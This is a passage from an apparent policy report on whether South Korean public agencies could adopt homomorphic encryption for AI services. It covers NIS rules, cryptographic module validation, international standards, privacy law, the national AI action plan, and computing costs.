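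These classes depend on what the information is about, so a medical record presumably stays sensitive when it is encrypted, and the official still can't send it to the chatbot. The NIS could make an exception for ciphertexts whose key never leaves the agency. Without such an exception, homomorphic encryption would mostly protect data on servers that the agency is already allowed to use.

An exception for sensitive information would be easier to justify than one for classified information, because classified information may have to stay secret for longer than the encryption can protect it.

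The question will become more urgent as agencies move to rented servers. Under the action plan, the interior ministry has until the end of 2026 to draw up a plan for moving existing public systems to private clouds in stages, working with the NIS and other bodies. The ministry must also require agencies to consider a private cloud for every new system.

### Validated cryptography

Public bodies that encrypt sensitive but unclassified information generally have to use an encryption module (software or hardware) that has passed the Korean Cryptographic Module Validation Program (KCMVP), which the NIS oversees. The programme covers conventional algorithms, including hash functions, digital signatures, key exchange and the Korean ciphers ARIA, SEED and LEA. It has no category for homomorphic encryption, and CKKS is not among its approved algorithms. RSA is approved, but with padding that removes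 its homomorphic property.

This doesn't have to stop a trial. An agency could add a second, approved layer of encryption when storing or sending the ciphertexts, but not while the server computes on them. If the NIS already allows that server to process plaintext, the agency can reasonably argue that homomorphic encryption is extra protection. That argument fails if the agency chose an untrusted server because the data would be encrypted.

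Approval could take years. Even AES, the most widely used cipher in the world, was missing from the KCMVP list for many years. South Korea's competition for post-quantum algorithms began in 2021 and announced its four winners in January 2025. Two of them, HAETAE and SMAUG-T, came from teams that included CryptoLab researchers, so the company has experience getting algorithms through a national selection.

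CKKS would also be awkward to test. A laboratory usually tests a conventional cipher by running it on a fixed key and message and checking that every bit of the output is correct. Two correct CKKS programs can give slightly different answers, such as 5.01 and 4.99, because they use different polynomials or round at different points, so the laboratory would have to decide how large an error is acceptable. It would also have to check that the software adds enough noise to results before anyone shares them.

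Independent testing matters because experts can overlook serious mistakes in advanced cryptography. In June, DigitalToday cited a Bloomberg report that an advanced AI had found a flaw in Zcash, a cryptocurrency that can hide the amounts people send. The flaw would have allowed unlimited counterfeiting. A similar mistake in a homomorphic-encryption library might be hard to notice because the server's operator can't read the results.

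### International standards

The NIS would find it easier to approve a scheme that already had an international standard. The 2019 international standard for homomorphic encryption, ISO/IEC 18033-6, covers only two partially homomorphic schemes, Paillier and a version of ElGamal, and neither supports all the computations a language model needs.

A newer series, ISO/IEC 28033, covers fully homomorphic encryption and has a part for CKKS, but it was still in draft in 2025. NIST has invited researchers to submit fully homomorphic schemes as part of its work on threshold cryptography, in which several parties share a key. NIST is collecting the submissions as reference material to study, so a submission doesn't become a US standard.

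In the meantime, developers rely on the community tables of safe parameters to choose a ring dimension and a modulus. An agency also needs a common format for keys and ciphertexts. Without one, it might have to decrypt and re-encrypt its whole archive to change supplier.

South Korea has already had trouble with cryptography that the rest of the world didn't support. It developed the SEED cipher in the late 1990s, and because web browsers lacked it, banks made customers install extra programs. Korean banking still depends on installable security software. DigitalToday reported that the committee's Security Special Committee, at its first regular meeting, discussed complaints that these programs are inconvenient and could give attackers a new way in. Homomorphic encryption would also require special software on each official's computer to encrypt and decrypt data there.

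### Encryption duties in privacy law

The Personal Information Protection Act and its safety standards already require some encryption. Organisations must store passwords in a scrambled form that they can't reverse. They must encrypt resident registration numbers, passport and driving licence numbers, bank account and card numbers, and biometric data such as fingerprints. They must also encrypt personal data sent over the internet.

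These duties require encryption of data in storage and in transit, but not while a program computes on it, so an agency can comply fully and still process every record in plaintext. The list of data that must be encrypted in storage also leaves out names, phone numbers and home addresses, which made up much of the data stolen from Coupang.

Homomorphic encryption alone might not satisfy the existing encryption duties, which require a safe algorithm. For a public body, that in practice means one the NIS has approved. An agency using homomorphic encryption would probably still have to store resident registration numbers under an approved cipher.

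The law gives organisations an indirect incentive to encrypt data, since the privacy regulator considers their efforts to do so when it sets a fine. Under the action plan, organisations that run programmes for finding and disclosing security flaws could also get lower fines after an incident, along with advantages in certification and government tenders. The ministries have until the end of 2026 to work out the details. They could offer the same advantages to organisations that keep data encrypted while using it, but the plan includes no such measure.

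### Are ciphertexts personal data?

Korean law defines personal data as information about a living person that identifies them, alone or when easily combined with other information. The definition takes into account the time, cost and technology that identification would reasonably require. Pseudonymised data, such as records in which a code replaces each name, still counts as personal data, but the law does not cover anonymous data.

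An encrypted patient record is clearly personal data for a hospital that holds the key, because the hospital can decrypt it at any time. An AI company that stores the ciphertext without the key could argue that the ciphertext is anonymous from its point of view, since it couldn't identify the patient with any reasonable amount of time or money.

European law has moved some way towards this view. In September 2025, in a case between the EU's data protection supervisor and its bank resolution board, the EU's highest court held that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for every recipient. That depends on whether the recipient has a realistic way to identify people. A Korean court might follow similar reasoning, but the judgment doesn't bind it.

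If the ciphertext is personal data, the hospital must sign a data-processing contract with the company, supervise the company, and meet extra conditions before sending the data abroad. If the ciphertext is anonymous, the company may have no duties under the privacy law at all.

Treating ciphertexts as personal data is the safer choice, because they can stop being anonymous even if the ciphertexts themselves don't change, for example when an employee leaks the key or a mathematician finds a faster attack. A company that had relied on the exemption might then find it had been holding millions of medical records with no contract or deletion date. The agency can still present homomorphic encryption to the regulator as a strong safeguard without waiting for a court to settle the definition.

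### What the action plan contains

Homomorphic encryption doesn't appear in the action plan's tasks on security, personal data, cloud computing or defence. The only advanced form of encryption in them is post-quantum cryptography, which protects data against quantum computers but doesn't allow computation on the data while it is encrypted. But several tasks concern problems that homomorphic encryption might help with.

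| Task | Lead body | Deadline | What it has to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | PIPC | End of 2027 | Safeguards against leaks from high-impact AI trained on personal data |
| 10 | Science ministry | End of 2030 | More research on AI security and post-quantum cryptography |
| 11 | NIS | June 2027 | A site for testing the safety and privacy of public-sector AI with simulated attacks |
| 31 | PIPC | End of 2026 | Rules for training AI on personal data that nobody has pseudonymised |
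| 31 | Science ministry | June 2026 | A design for a cloud service in which companies can share unpublished data |
| 76 | Defence ministry | End of 2026 | Security rules for a defence cloud |
| 91 | PIPC | June 2026 | A plan to stop the illegal circulation of personal data |

The PIPC wants AI developers to be able to train on original data in a secure cloud, after a regulatory review and with "appropriate" security measures. It argues that pseudonymising data can make it less useful, for example when a self-driving car has to learn from real faces. The guidelines could list homomorphic encryption as one such measure, but a trusted execution environment would be a more realistic choice for most developers. Training a model takes far more computation than running it, and published work on encrypted training is mostly limited to fine-tuning small models.

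Linking medical records is a better fit. According to the plan, hospitals match pseudonymised records using names, phone numbers and addresses, and often fail to connect records that belong to the same patient. The PIPC and two ministries have until the end of 2026 to improve the matching. Two hospitals could encrypt their patients' identity numbers under a jointly held key. A server would subtract one encrypted number from the other and multiply the difference by a random number. The result would decrypt to 0 if the identity numbers matched and to a meaningless number if they didn't. This takes far less computation than a language model.

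The industrial data service could also use homomorphic encryption, because companies refuse to share data that might reveal their secrets. The companies would first have to agree on a joint key.

In defence, managing encryption keys may be harder than computing on encrypted data. The committee says in its background notes that the military has no standard for managing keys when it connects its systems to civilian clouds. It also lacks a common way to classify and label its data. The ministry supported CryptoLab's prize-winning trial, but the military could hardly expand it safely without deciding who holds the keys.

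The interior ministry has until the end of 2026 to build the government's common AI platform, which will connect officials to several language models and let agencies switch to a better one at any time. Homomorphic encryption makes switching harder, because engineers have to fit the polynomials to each model. New models appear every few months, so the encrypted version would probably always be some way behind.

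### Security policy after the seminar

The committee and the NIS continued to work on security after April, but the published accounts of their later meetings don't mention homomorphic encryption.

The first regular meeting of the Security Special Committee is easy to confuse with the seminar. The NIS attended the seminar but was apparently absent from the meeting, since the committee planned to include it in the next one. DigitalToday gave the meeting's date only as a Wednesday afternoon. It was probably 15 April or a later Wednesday, rather than 8 April, because officials reviewed Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had disclosed in the United States on 7 April. They shared assessments of the model along with the views of companies and experts, which they could hardly have collected in less than a day.

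The members agreed that the country needed real-time defences based on AI, closer links between its foundation model project and its security work, and more international cooperation. These measures are mainly meant to keep intruders out or catch them quickly. The chair, Lee Won-tae, warned that "security could become an obstacle to the AI transformation" if policy failed to keep up with technology. Encrypted language models would be such an obstacle if the government made agencies use them at today's speeds.

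About 50 people attended the June seminar on reporting security flaws, including the science minister and officials from the NIS and the PIPC, DigitalToday reported. The seminar accompanied a trial with 15 companies and public institutions, including LG Uplus, which is also testing homomorphic encryption. The trial runs until the end of the year, and only South Korean nationals aged 19 or over may take part as hackers.

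On 8 September, the committee marked its first anniversary by announcing that it would make security a basic principle at every stage of AI, from development to operation. Park Jong-jin (2026), in *국가AI전략위, AI 보안 전면화·국방 특화 AI 등 성과 낸다*, reports that the Security Special Committee will draw up a Korean cybersecurity framework for AI compatible with other countries' systems. The defence and security subcommittee planned to start opening five centres that month for sharing military data and testing AI.

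The new framework would be a good place to specify when an AI service must keep data encrypted during use. The emphasis on compatibility probably favours trusted execution environments for now, since the large cloud companies already sell them. Homomorphic encryption would have a better chance of adoption once the ISO series is complete.

### Money and computing power

The action plan's most specific security project is an AI model for cyber defence, which the committee calls the K-cybersecurity LLM. The science ministry had until June 2026 to plan it. Developers would train the model on Korean threat reports and malware so that it could detect attacks and help analysts respond. They would work in a closed national cloud to keep the training data from leaking. The published design does not include homomorphic encryption.

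The ministry also has to raise investment in new security technology to about 3 per cent of the total research budget by the end of 2030. The government proposed 35.3 trillion won for research in 2026, so 3 per cent would be about 1.06 trillion won a year. That money has to pay for areas including AI security, attack detection and post-quantum cryptography, and the plan reserves no share for computing on encrypted data.

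Infrastructure has larger and earlier targets. The government wants at least 50,000 advanced GPUs by the end of 2028. It is also setting up a fund of at least 150 trillion won and wants as much of it as possible to go to AI, including data centres and Korean AI chips. The fund consists largely of loans and investments, so its size isn't directly comparable with a research budget. Still, the government has clearly prioritised building AI capacity over protecting the data that will pass through it.

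More GPUs would help encrypted models, but not nearly enough. South Korea has about 1.2 million civil servants. If the government used all 50,000 GPUs only for encrypted prompts, in groups of eight, and each 100-word prompt took the 25.3 seconds that You and colleagues measured on eight H100s, each civil servant could submit about 18 prompts a day.

Writing answers would take much longer. CryptoLab's researchers and their colleagues estimated 33 seconds per token on eight gaming cards. At that rate, the same 50,000 GPUs could produce about 164,000 answers a day, each 100 tokens long, enough to give each civil servant one a week. Data-centre GPUs should be faster than gaming cards, but the estimate leaves out some of the work.

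Procurement rules make it risky to order such a system early. The committee says government computer projects worth more than 30 billion won spend at least three and a half years in planning and feasibility reviews. Encrypted models are getting faster so quickly that a specification written at the start would be badly out of date by the end. The committee wants a faster procurement system for AI and had set itself a deadline of June 2026 to design one.

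Officials also have personal reasons to be cautious. The committee describes a risk-averse culture in which civil servants hesitate to try new technology, partly because auditors may blame them if it fails. An official who chose an encryption scheme that the NIS hadn't approved would be easy to blame. The plan calls for clear rules on when auditors should excuse an honest failure, which would make a small trial easier to approve.

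Starting with encrypted search would take far less computing power. The fastest of the more protective methods that Kermarrec and colleagues tested answered 12 queries per second on one ordinary server, or about a million a day, which is almost one for every civil servant. The method isn't CKKS, but the result suggests that an agency could test encrypted search without waiting for any of the 50,000 GPUs.
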